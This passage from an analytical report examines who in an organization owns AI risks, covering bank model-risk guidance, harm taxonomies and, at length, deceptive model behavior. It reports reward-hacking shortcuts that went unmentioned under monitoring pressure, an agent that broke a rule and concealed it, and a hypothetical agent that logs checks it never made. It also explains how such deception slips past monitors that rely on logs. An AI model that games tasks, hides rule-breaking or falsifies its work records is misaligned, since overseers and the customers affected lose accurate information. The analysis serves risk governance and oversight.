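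A diagnosis can also name more than one cause. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to detect people who had sent a stand-in to take their English test for a British visa. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a test invalid only if two staff members agreed, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then canceled thousands of visas. Hoffmann presents this as a failure of human oversight, but the software was also at fault. If a register allowed only one cause, its author would have to choose between a function that could fix the software and one that could train the reviewers, and the other cause would have no owner.

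### When the function's scope leaves out the system

Sometimes the cause is clear and a suitable function exists, but its rules don't cover the system. Model risk management at American banks has been a good example since April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their guidance on it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, supersedes SR 11-7 from 2011. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

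The guidance describes a function that nearly passes this report's test for a risk owner. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts critically examine a model at every stage, from development to monitoring. These experts should have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change", so they would have information and at least some means. The guidance also recommends that banks name the individuals responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model. It applies all this to models that a bank buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

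But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI carries out tasks with some independence. Other kinds of AI remain in scope. The definition of a model might have excluded many chatbots anyway, since it covers only complex methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", and many chatbots produce text, such as an explanation of a bank's fees.

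Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and an AI agent to collect the documents, run the model and write to the applicant. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent, even if the agent feeds last year's salary into the model or tells the applicant the wrong reason for a refusal. Model validators could correctly report that the score was right for the data it received. A cause-based list would still put the error under "model" or a similar heading, which would make model validation the obvious function to examine it, but regulators would not have instructed that function to do so.

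Under the same footnote, a bank's own "risk management and governance practices" should guide its choice of controls for any tool that the guidance doesn't cover. The footnote doesn't name a function to own these tools, so a bank can still give its chatbots to the model risk team, and a well-run bank may do so. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The exclusion therefore removes the default owner for these systems without removing any legal duty to manage them.

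Commentators disagree about how much this matters. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. Under the old rules, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. AI agents often work in chains, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and the piece criticizes SR 26-2 for not specifying who governs the consequences. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the regulators left these systems out because any fixed framework would soon be out of date, not necessarily because banks don't need to govern them. The footnote supports this second reading. Even so, each bank still has to find an owner by itself,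 and it might not notice that it has to.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) described the request as still planned and noted that such a request imposes no rules but helps agencies gather views before they decide whether to act. The agencies had apparently not published it by early December, so its questions, including any about who should own these systems, remain unknown.

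Banks have not been waiting for guidance, and the OCC hasn't asked them to. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note from May, reports that the OCC said banks might consider using more generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions. The OCC also warned of poor explainability, poisoned data and validation methods that are still developing. A model risk team would normally handle most of these problems.

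On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. If an AI system adds to a credit, compliance or operational risk, the bank should manage that contribution within the existing category. This seems sensible, and it would make whoever already owns lending compliance responsible for the loan agent's wrong letter. But it assumes that every AI risk fits a category the bank already has.

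The framework also bases the strength of controls more on the possible consequences, the system's independence and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can make payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems. A bank may also name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. Such an owner would be responsible for the loan agent whether its next mistake came from the data, the model or an employee.

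However, the OCC says only "may", since the framework creates no requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also comes from the OCC alone, so state-chartered banks, which the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises at the federal level, still have the April footnote as guidance.

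## Sorting by harm: which functions end up accountable

The OCC in effect told banks to keep their existing risk categories and ask what AI adds to each one. People who sort AI risks by harm do much the same on a larger scale. They start with damage organizations already know about, such as leaked medical records or unfair hiring, and ask how AI could cause it.

### The main lists

The Domain Taxonomy is the half of the MIT repository that Slattery and colleagues organized by effects. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

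| Domain | Subdomains, in brief |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; worse performance for some groups |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of sensitive information; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared picture of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
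| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competitive races; governance failure; environmental damage |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from several AI systems interacting |

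Slattery and colleagues suggest that organizations use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The earlier frameworks that the researchers examined covered an average of only eight subdomains.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a shorter list, of twelve generative AI risks, in its voluntary guide *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1. Some are clearly harms, such as environmental damage, loss of privacy and harmful bias. Others are events, such as "confabulation", NIST's word for false statements that a model makes confidently. "Value chain and component integration" is closer to a cause, since it covers data, models and software from poorly vetted suppliers. NIST acknowledges this mixture and says it labeled each risk by its "outcome, object, or source".

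Gipiškis and colleagues proposed a list containing only harms. They divide direct harms, which result from what an AI system produces or does, into four groups: operational harms such as transport failures, harmful content, harms to society, and violations of laws or rights. A separate branch covers indirect harms, such as the energy that AI hardware uses or the exploitation of the workers who make it.

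Auditors need a list of risks they can test systems against. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) present the one their audit firm, Eticas, uses. It has ten categories and 70 subcategories, each narrow enough for a single test procedure. If assessing a risk would take two different methods, they split it in two.

### From harm to function

None of these lists assigns harms to departments. NIST comes closest by attaching "AI actor tasks" to its suggested actions, but several departments might do tasks such as "AI Deployment" and "Governance and Oversight". The functions below are therefore inferred, as they were for causes.

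| Harm | Example | Function likely to receive it | What that function can usually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | A chatbot reveals a customer's address | Privacy | Limit the personal data that goes in, notify the customer |
| Physical injury | A warehouse robot hurts workers | Workplace or product safety | Stop the machine, investigate the accident |
| Fraud | A scammer clones a customer's voice to empty her account | Fraud | Block the payment, refund the customer |
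| Discrimination | A hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men | Compliance or human resources | Compare outcomes, suspend the tool, review past decisions |
| Security breach | An attacker tricks an AI assistant into handing over files | Security | Close the access, restrict the assistant's permissions |

Most of these matches are easier to make than the ones for causes, though a familiar word can be misleading. At a company that builds AI models, "safety" could mean the team that tests models for dangerous behavior or the people who investigate warehouse accidents. Slattery and colleagues give a similar example, "privacy", which some frameworks use for a model that leaks its training data and others for freedom from government surveillance. A company's privacy office could work on the leak but would have little to do with the surveillance.

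### Laws, trained staff and victims

The functions in the table can build on procedures they already have. A privacy officer knows whom to notify after a leak, and a fraud team has a way to freeze a payment. Outside rules also support them. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their categories with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks, they found close matches for bias, privacy and security in ten or more. An owner who can cite a regulation will probably get an engineer's attention more easily.

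This support can weaken, because AI 600-1 is a companion to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which NIST is now revising. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from that framework. The framework is voluntary, so removing the references doesn't change discrimination law. Work on misinformation is more vulnerable, because few companies have a department for it and a compliance team might have been relying on the framework to justify the work.

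Sorting by harm also draws attention to the people who get hurt, whether or not their losses affect the organization's own objectives. In the Arkansas home care case, an official could have recorded "people are losing care" months before anyone found the error in the algorithm. In its examples of bias, NIST asks whether somebody is worse off than they would have been without any AI system, a test that would have suited this case. The test is harder to apply when a tool helps everyone but helps some groups less, and NIST accepts that people disagree about whether such a gap is a harm.

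### When the owner of the harm cannot change the model

Galdon Clavell and colleagues demonstrate their method with a privacy test, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The testers put an email address into a conversation and then tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did so when they simply asked. It revealed the address in 51% of trials after they showed it one example of a model giving away an address, and in 84% after three examples. The audit method gives this an E, the lowest grade.

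The model is long out of date, but a privacy office that got the same result today would face the same choices. It could tell staff to keep email addresses out of conversations with the chatbot, which would remove this particular danger without changing the model. It could also ask for a filter on the chatbot's answers.

The privacy office has fewer options when a model repeats personal data that it memorized in training. The data is in the model itself, so the office has no database record to delete, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that conventional data protection controls don't reach it. Yet they grade these leaks more strictly than leaks of data that a user typed in, because the user has at least some idea of the exposure. Their highest severity level starts when a model reveals 30% of the data that testers look for if the data was memorized, and 60% if a user typed it in.

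At a company that trains its own models, the privacy office can still own this risk if it can get engineers to retrain the model or block its release. The appliance shop rents its model, so its privacy officer can at most switch the chatbot off or press for a new vendor. NIST suggests that organizations plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Halting the chatbot stops the harm, but a privacy officer may hesitate to do something so drastic over one leaked address.

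Changing the model matters less when a criminal controls it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database into the MIT domains, and 15% fell under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. If a scammer clones a customer's voice with somebody else's software, her bank can't repair that software. Its fraud team is still a suitable owner for the risk because it can delay the payment and call her back.

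### One fault, several complaints

Suppose a recruitment agency uses a language model to summarize job applications, and the model sometimes invents details. It writes that one applicant has a chronic illness, and she complains to the privacy office. It adds false career gaps to the summaries of several older applicants, and human resources investigates possible age discrimination. An employer complains that a candidate doesn't have the degree listed in his summary, and the sales team apologizes.

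Each function received a harm that belonged to it and dealt with it sensibly. None has a reason to look through the others' complaints, so the agency could keep using the model for months before anybody noticed that a single fault had caused all three harms. NIST describes similar connections, warning that a model's inferences about a person can do harm even when false, and that wrong inferences can contribute to discriminatory decisions.

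Assigning each risk to only one category makes the connection harder to find. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap but filed every risk under the single most relevant one, much as European banks must do with losses. Rao and colleagues had a language model repeat that sorting, and its choice of domain matched the human coders' 83% of the time. Many of the remaining risks could reasonably go in either domain. If an organization assigned owners by domain, roughly one risk in six could go to a different function depending on who filed it. The figure for human readers is unknown because Slattery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether outsiders sort risks the same way.

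The banks' flags would help here. If all three complaints carried the label "summary model", anyone who searched for it would find them together. But somebody must have the duty to search, and a purely harm-based list doesn't assign it to anyone.

### Warnings before anyone gets hurt

Galdon Clavell and colleagues mention the danger that an AI agent with permission to delete things might read too much into an instruction. Suppose the appliance shop tests an agent that removes duplicate customer records on a copy of its database, and the agent also deletes several hundred records that are not duplicates. No customer loses anything, because the real database is untouched.

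It isn't obvious which harm the deletions would have caused in the real database. They might have canceled warranties, breached data protection law or just annoyed the sales team. Compliance, privacy and sales could each decide that the test result was somebody else's concern, or nobody's, since there was no incident to report.

This is partly habit, since security teams routinely record weaknesses that no attacker has used. They can because they usually have some idea what an attacker would gain. A warning is harder to place when the same behavior could lead to many different harms or to none.

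Harm lists also differ in how much evidence a risk needs to be included. NIST limited AI 600-1 to risks with existing evidence in 2024 and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. Sheppard Mullin's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* (2024), a law firm's summary, shows that an earlier draft's category for "human-AI configuration" included badly specified goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The final definition of that category mentions neither and deals with how people respond to AI, for example by trusting it too much.

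NIST's rule about evidence may explain the change, although the final text does warn, under confabulation, that a model could falsely claim to be human. A company that adopted the twelve risks would therefore have a category for a complaint from a customer who believed such a claim, but no obvious one for a model that concealed a mistake during pre-release testing.

### The domain that is not a harm

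Gipiškis and colleagues criticize the MIT repository for not cleanly separating cause from effect. They note that some categories in its Domain Taxonomy, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be causes.

They are right about that domain. A model can lack robustness, meaning that it fails when conditions change, without having hurt anyone. The harm occurs if it then misdiagnoses a patient or crashes a car. The same objection applies to "governance failure" and security weaknesses, which are in other MIT domains. Slattery and colleagues do call the taxonomy a catalog of "hazards and harms", so they didn't promise a list of effects alone, but elsewhere in the same paper they describe it as capturing harms.

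The AI Risk Repository's taxonomy started from a 2022 list by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, which had six areas of harm from language models. Many risks fitted none of the six. Failures and limitations of AI systems were among the most common of these, so they became a seventh domain, which works largely as a residual category.

Rao and colleagues collected 2,863 risks that developers had described in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They then had a language model sort these risks twice, once into the seven MIT domains and once into the six categories of a DeepMind list.

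With the MIT list, 37% of the risks went into the seventh domain and 44% into discrimination and toxicity. With the DeepMind list, the model put risks it couldn't clearly classify under "representation and toxicity", which ended up with more than 62% of the list. An organization that sorted risks this way could send its hate speech team a complaint about a model that can't handle long documents. A careful person might have left some of these risks unsorted, but those risks would then probably have had no owner.

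Part of the problem is that the lists omit some harms. In one incident that Rao and colleagues place in the seventh domain, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The MIT list has no subdomain for accidental injury. If it had one, the incident could go straight to workplace safety, and the residual category would shrink a little. But no extra harm category would fit "lack of robustness", because that can lead to almost any harm on the list.

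Other taxonomies have the same problem. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that most taxonomies mix harms with causes, yet their own ten categories include reliability, governance and "agentic AI", none of which is a harm. They defend the governance category from their experience with more than fifty systems, where they often found that an AI system discriminated because no one had required a fairness check before launch. Gipiškis and colleagues moved technical failures from their harm list to a separate list of risk sources, but their harms still include cyberattacks and automated decision-making, which happen before anyone is hurt.

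### Who would own the leftovers

A residual category rarely matches a function, because its contents may have nothing in common except that they didn't fit elsewhere. In the MIT domain, for example, a bank's model validators could take on robustness and perhaps transparency. An AI developer's safety team could handle dangerous capabilities and systems that pursue their own goals. Few organizations have anybody in charge of AI welfare, and only 3% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention it.

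The appliance shop, which has none of these specialists, might well give the whole domain to IT, since "system failures" sounds like IT's work. IT could restart the chatbot after a crash, but it would hardly know how to tell whether the chatbot was pursuing the wrong goal.

The category's contents are also uneven. Of the developers' risks that Rao and colleagues sorted, 35% were lack of capability or robustness, which made up nearly all of this category, and less than 1% were AI pursuing its own goals. Anyone choosing an owner by workload would pick a team that is good at finding ordinary errors. That team would also receive the rare cases in which a model behaved as if it had a goal of its own, and these would look much like everything else in its queue.

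A large AI developer is the main exception. Its safety team may have a remit close to the seventh domain, so that team would be the natural owner of the residual category. This is less helpful to the thousands of companies that only use the developer's models.

### Whether a mixed list is good enough

Gipiškis and colleagues don't think the untidiness matters much. They write that there is "no obvious best way" to organize a long list of risk sources, that any useful arrangement will do, and that completeness matters more. The same could apply to a list of harms.

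This seems right for finding risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues checked their list against NIST's twelve risks and found that it covered seven directly, four partly and one, intellectual property, not at all. The comparison revealed this omission even though both lists mix causes with harms. The omission doesn't necessarily leave the risk without an owner, because a company's legal department probably handles copyright whether or not an auditor's list mentions it.

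Assigning owners is a harder test for NIST's list. The bank's loan agent from earlier sometimes tells applicants the wrong reason for a refusal. Someone could file this under confabulation, which points to the product team that runs the agent. If the underlying model came from a vendor, "value chain" would be equally reasonable and would point to the people who manage suppliers. If the errors affected one ethnic group more than others, the problem would also count as harmful bias, and compliance would expect to hear about it. Because all these categories are defensible, each team can reasonably claim that the problem belongs to another.

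The harms-only list makes it clearer who owns the risk. A false reason for refusing a loan affects the applicant's legal rights, so the risk goes to compliance. But compliance may never see the letters, and it can't correct the agent unless it can get the product team to act. Removing causes from the list therefore settles who owns the risk, but compliance may own it in name only.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a more promising idea, although they use it for tests, not owners. They record a harm once and list beneath it the mechanisms by which it can come about. For leaks of personal data, these include memorization, disclosure of what a user typed in, and one customer's data reaching another. They have tests for memorization and disclosure but not yet for leaks between customers, and they leave that entry visibly empty. (They publish the mechanisms only for a few worked examples, so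 other organizations would have to write most of their own.)

A company could add a column to its risk register naming the function that can act on each mechanism. The shop would list the privacy office beside disclosure, because that office can keep customers' details out of the chatbot. The space beside memorization would stay blank until someone at the shop or its vendor agreed to take responsibility for it.

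## Where deceptive model behavior falls

Listing mechanisms beside each harm helps only if someone can tell which mechanism is causing the harm. People often learn what an AI agent did by reading its own record of its work. If that record is false, the team that should own the problem may see no sign of it.

### Error, misuse and deception

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies can follow the code to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes behavior that evades oversight, such as detecting a test and then underperforming on it.

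Read literally, this would cover the appliance shop's chatbot, which would have given every customer the same outdated return period. The drafters probably didn't want that, since the code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability separately from a tendency to deceive, but the glossary doesn't distinguish between them.

One workable test is to compare what a model reports with the information it had. The chatbot's answer matched its outdated document, so the answer was an error. Suppose instead that an agent reports reading a customer's file, but its own action history shows it never opened the file. The correct information was available to the agent, and its report contradicted that information. A single report like this could be a glitch, but if the agent produces them regularly, people who read its reports will regularly believe something false.

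Applying this test doesn't require knowing whether the model "meant" to mislead anyone, but it leaves some hard cases. For example, a model that invents a court ruling may contradict nothing in its documents. Most people would call that an error, although a lawyer who relies on the ruling is just as badly misled.

In deceptive model behavior, a model misleads its own users or overseers although none of them asked it to. This differs from people using AI to deceive each other. When a scammer clones a customer's voice, the software does what its user wants, and a fraud team can look for a person with a bank account and a motive.

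### Two documented cases

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task. For example, a model could write a program that recognizes the test questions and returns the expected answers.

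*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the visible reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so Google attributes the decline to the pressure on the reasoning.

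If the signs are a fair measure of the shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A team that monitored the model by searching for talk of shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

These figures don't show that the model planned to mislead anyone. Training penalized certain words, and the model used them less. The result still fits the code's definition, because anyone relying on the written reasoning would have believed that the model was cheating less. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

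*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes the other case, which is closer to everyday office work. An agent from an official tutorial by Google and Kaggle, a data science website, had an explicit rule in its instructions. One of its tools returned an unexpected response, although nobody was attacking the system or trying to trick it. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged the rule and the option of refusing the task, which would have followed the rule. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. In its reasoning, it also discussed the concealment and what an evaluator would be able to see.

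This is about as clear as such cases get, because the model wrote down so much of what it was doing, but it is only one model in one setup. The post calls the behavior "scheming-lite", meaning conduct that is only "consistent with" knowingly pursuing the wrong goals, so even here the label does not establish intent.

Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is good news if the measurements would also catch cheating that the models didn't mention. In Google's run, a measurement that counted only the cheating mentioned by the model would have improved while cheating increased.

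### Five places in the European code

The European code mentions deception, or AI models that act against their developers, in at least five places. The functions in the table are inferred, since the code does not match its lists with departments. (It covers responsibility for systemic risks in a separate commitment.)

| Place in the code | What it covers | Function likely to receive it at a developer |
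|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and to evade human oversight | The team that tests for dangerous abilities |
| Propensities | A tendency to use such abilities in harmful ways | Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals people intend |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, possibly because of deception | AI safety |
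| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior, including by deception | The team that deals with misuse |
| Insider threats | Hostile operations by people or AI models with access to sensitive resources | Security |

The code lists both abilities and tendencies as sources of risk, and separately lists loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks that developers must always consider. It also names five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and deception isn't one of them. This is fairly consistent, because a false belief can lead to many kinds of damage but isn't damage in itself.

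Every placement makes sense for some kind of deception, but small, routine deception fits the lower rows badly. Harmful manipulation has to target "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which a false entry in a work log doesn't do. Loss of control is also a poor match, because the people in charge could still switch the agent off if they knew they had a reason to. The definition of insider threats groups AI models with disgruntled employees and industrial spies, which is helpful to a security team. However, a security team would look for hostile operations, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and would have no particular reason to check whether an agent had really read a file.

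The drafters weren't trying to cover cases like this. They assumed that the rules would apply only to five to fifteen developers and to risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. So a bank or shop that borrowed the code's lists for its own register would find several mentions of deception but no obvious category for an agent that misreports its work.

### California makes deception an incident

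California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, treats deception as an event. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and assess catastrophic risks. It also sets up a system for reporting "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

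An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of incident. Three require harm: unauthorized access to a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The other is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not anyone is harmed. A developer can therefore report the deception without having to guess which harm it would have caused, the difficulty the shop had with its record-deleting agent.

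The category is narrow, though. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The law as passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that skips a check on a card payment would fall far short of that. The deception must be aimed at the developer, so misleading a bank's staff would not count, however often it happened.

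Reporting deadlines are also hard to apply to deception. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the law, states that developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death. If a model successfully deceives its developer, the 15 days don't begin. The same explanation describes the incident as a model "deliberately" evading safeguards, and a developer that reads the law this way would have to judge intent before deciding whether to report. Two developers with identical logs could therefore disagree about whether the behavior is a reportable incident or a bug to fix.

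### How three developers file it

Google divides deceptive model behavior between misuse and misalignment, its term for models acting against people's intentions. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models, puts "harmful manipulation" under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks. The concern is that somebody will use a persuasive model to change people's beliefs on a large scale.

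Google's framework puts deception of the company's own staff under a heading that combines misalignment with the automation of AI research. It sets a "stealth and situational awareness" level for models that can find out relevant facts about where they are running and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches this level, Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally. According to Google DeepMind (2025), an earlier version of the framework had warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively".

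The level is based on ability, which suits Google's purpose. But a model well below the level could still fill a bank's records with false entries, because an agent needs very little ability to write "file checked" in a box.

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon divides deceptive behavior in the same way. Deliberate underperformance on tests has a subsection in the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which falls under misuse. Manipulation is nearby, also under misuse. Cheating comes some fifty pages later, in an assessment of the model's alignment under "loss of control". Checking for underperformance in the weapons chapter makes sense, because a model that concealed its knowledge of pathogens would make the weapons tests worthless. Concealed hacking skills would likewise make the cybersecurity tests worthless, but that chapter has no such subsection, though the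 testers may cover the matter elsewhere.

The framework's one-paragraph section on governance describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but it doesn't name the function responsible for misalignment. A company has no duty to publish its organization chart, so this omission proves little about whether Google has assigned that responsibility internally.

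The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates "Tracked Categories", which have thresholds and required safeguards, from "Research Categories", whose dangers the company is still working out. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its stronger emphasis on models evading safeguards. The tracked categories, however, are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of that version, found that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

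Protection against a deceptive model would then depend on how well the model can hack. OpenAI has applied the framework in this way. Its September 1, 2026 post *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and discussed alignment and monitoring among the safeguards that this required. This makes some sense, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do a lot of damage if it also deceived its overseers. But a model that wrote convincing false reports and was bad at hacking would not trigger any safeguards.

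This may be changing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed written safety arguments before training continues, with a separate section on investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage. Researchers contain a model during development, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behavior during internal use, and further safeguards cover misuse and misalignment after release. Sorting by stage seems to suit deception better, because nobody has to decide whether a false report counts as a cyber risk.

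Anthropic (2025) dealt with the subject in a separate pilot report on the risk of catastrophe from "misaligned actions" by its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the report. Anthropic described it as "not currently load-bearing," meaning that the company's scaling policy did not yet depend on the analysis. The model had not crossed the policy's relevant threshold for AI research ability.

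More recently, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety priorities has no goal for alignment. The roadmap lists only some of the company's priorities, so the omission is weak evidence about how much alignment work Anthropic does. But outsiders can't use the roadmap to check progress on alignment.

All three companies employ people who study deceptive models, and one of those people would probably examine a serious case whichever risk category the company had put it in. Most organizations that use the models have no one who studies this.

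### Two hundred false records a month

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle 40,000 card disputes a month, such as claims that a parcel never arrived or that the customer doesn't recognize a payment. Before deciding each one, the agent must check the merchant's records and the cardholder's file, and log that it has done so. In 0.5% of disputes, or 200 a month, it logs a check it never made.

In 80 cases the agent refuses a customer's claim when the merchant's records would have shown that she was right. In 60 cases it pays a false claim when those records would have shown that the parcel arrived. In 40 cases it sends details of a cardholder's payments to her old address, where a stranger opens the letter, when the file would have shown that she had moved. In the other 20 cases the agent's decision happens to be right.

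The bank sorts its risks by harm, so it sends the cases to different functions. The table also has figures for an agent that does this in 2% of disputes, with the consequences split in the same proportions.

| Result of the missing check | Function | Cases a month at 0.5% | Cases a month at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wrongly refused | Compliance | 80 | 320 |
| False claim paid | Fraud | 60 | 240 |
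| Personal data disclosed | Privacy | 40 | 160 |
| No harm | None | 20 | 80 |
| Total | | 200 | 800 |

Each of the three functions escalates a problem to senior managers when it reaches 100 cases in a month. Assume for now that they all count their cases correctly. At 0.5%, compliance has 80 cases, fraud has 60 and privacy has 40, so nobody escalates. The model team, which looks after causes, is also satisfied because accuracy is 99.5% and its target is 99%.

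Over a year, the agent writes 2,400 false records and wrongly refuses 960 customers, although nobody has broken a rule. If one function had counted all the false records, the count would have reached 100 when the rate was only 0.25%.

When 2% of records are false, the same arrangement works quite well. All three functions exceed 100 cases, and the model team sees 98% and misses its target. Compliance would escalate at 250 false records a month, a rate of 0.625%. The model team would miss its target above 400, and privacy would reach its threshold at 500. These rules therefore leave a gap only for problems that stay small in every column.

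The bank could lower its thresholds. If compliance escalated at 50 cases, it would catch this problem at 0.5%, but it would also bother senior managers with many ordinary mix-ups that its staff could handle.

### When the log is the only evidence

We cannot assume that everyone can count correctly. Reviewers in the disputes department read a sample of the logs, but the log shows a completed check in all 200 cases. The functions would learn of a case only in some other way, such as from a customer's complaint or a letter returned by a stranger.

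Suppose a quarter of the harmful cases come to light this way. At the 2% error rate, compliance would then know of 80 cases, fraud of 60 and privacy of 40. They saw the same numbers at 0.5% when they could count every case, and again nobody escalates. If the model team counted only the errors that came to light, it would find 180 in 40,000 and report an accuracy of about 99.5%, although the true figure is 98%.

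A quarter is probably too high for fraud, since people who make false claims don't complain when the bank pays them. It may be too low for customers who lost a lot of money. The bank can't estimate the share from the log, which matters more than the exact figure.

The false log also affects how each function handles the cases it finds. When a refused customer complains, compliance looks up the dispute, finds the check recorded as complete and refuses her again, with a letter saying that the bank has reviewed the merchant's records. The fraud team may use old disputes to train its software to recognize honest claims. Those disputes include the 60 false claims, marked as verified, so the software could learn to let similar ones through. A privacy officer who gets a vague report about a misdirected letter might see the address recorded as confirmed and decide that there was nobody to notify.

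A false record weakens the controls of every function that uses it, including those whose staff don't know about the agent. It also enters the bank's loss history, where the refused customers won't appear and the false claims will look like ordinary payments. An ordinary harm doesn't usually spread this way. If a robot injures a worker, for example, the fraud team's data are unaffected.

Under the three lines model, the disputes department owns this risk because it runs the agent. It has the duty and can switch the agent off, but it lacks the information because its reviewers rely on the agent's log. It is therefore a nominal owner. IT could get the information in an afternoon by comparing the agent's log with the list that the merchant records system would normally keep of who opened which record and when. But IT has no duty to look into card disputes, and nobody in disputes has had a reason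 to ask IT for the comparison.

An employee who recorded 200 checks she hadn't made would be easier for the bank to deal with. The bank would discipline her, and her manager would review her other work. If she did it for gain, the losses could be classified as internal fraud, one of the Basel event types. An agent has no manager in this sense and gains nothing, so the bank would probably file the losses under "execution, delivery and process management", which also covers typing errors.

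### Why intent is hard to establish

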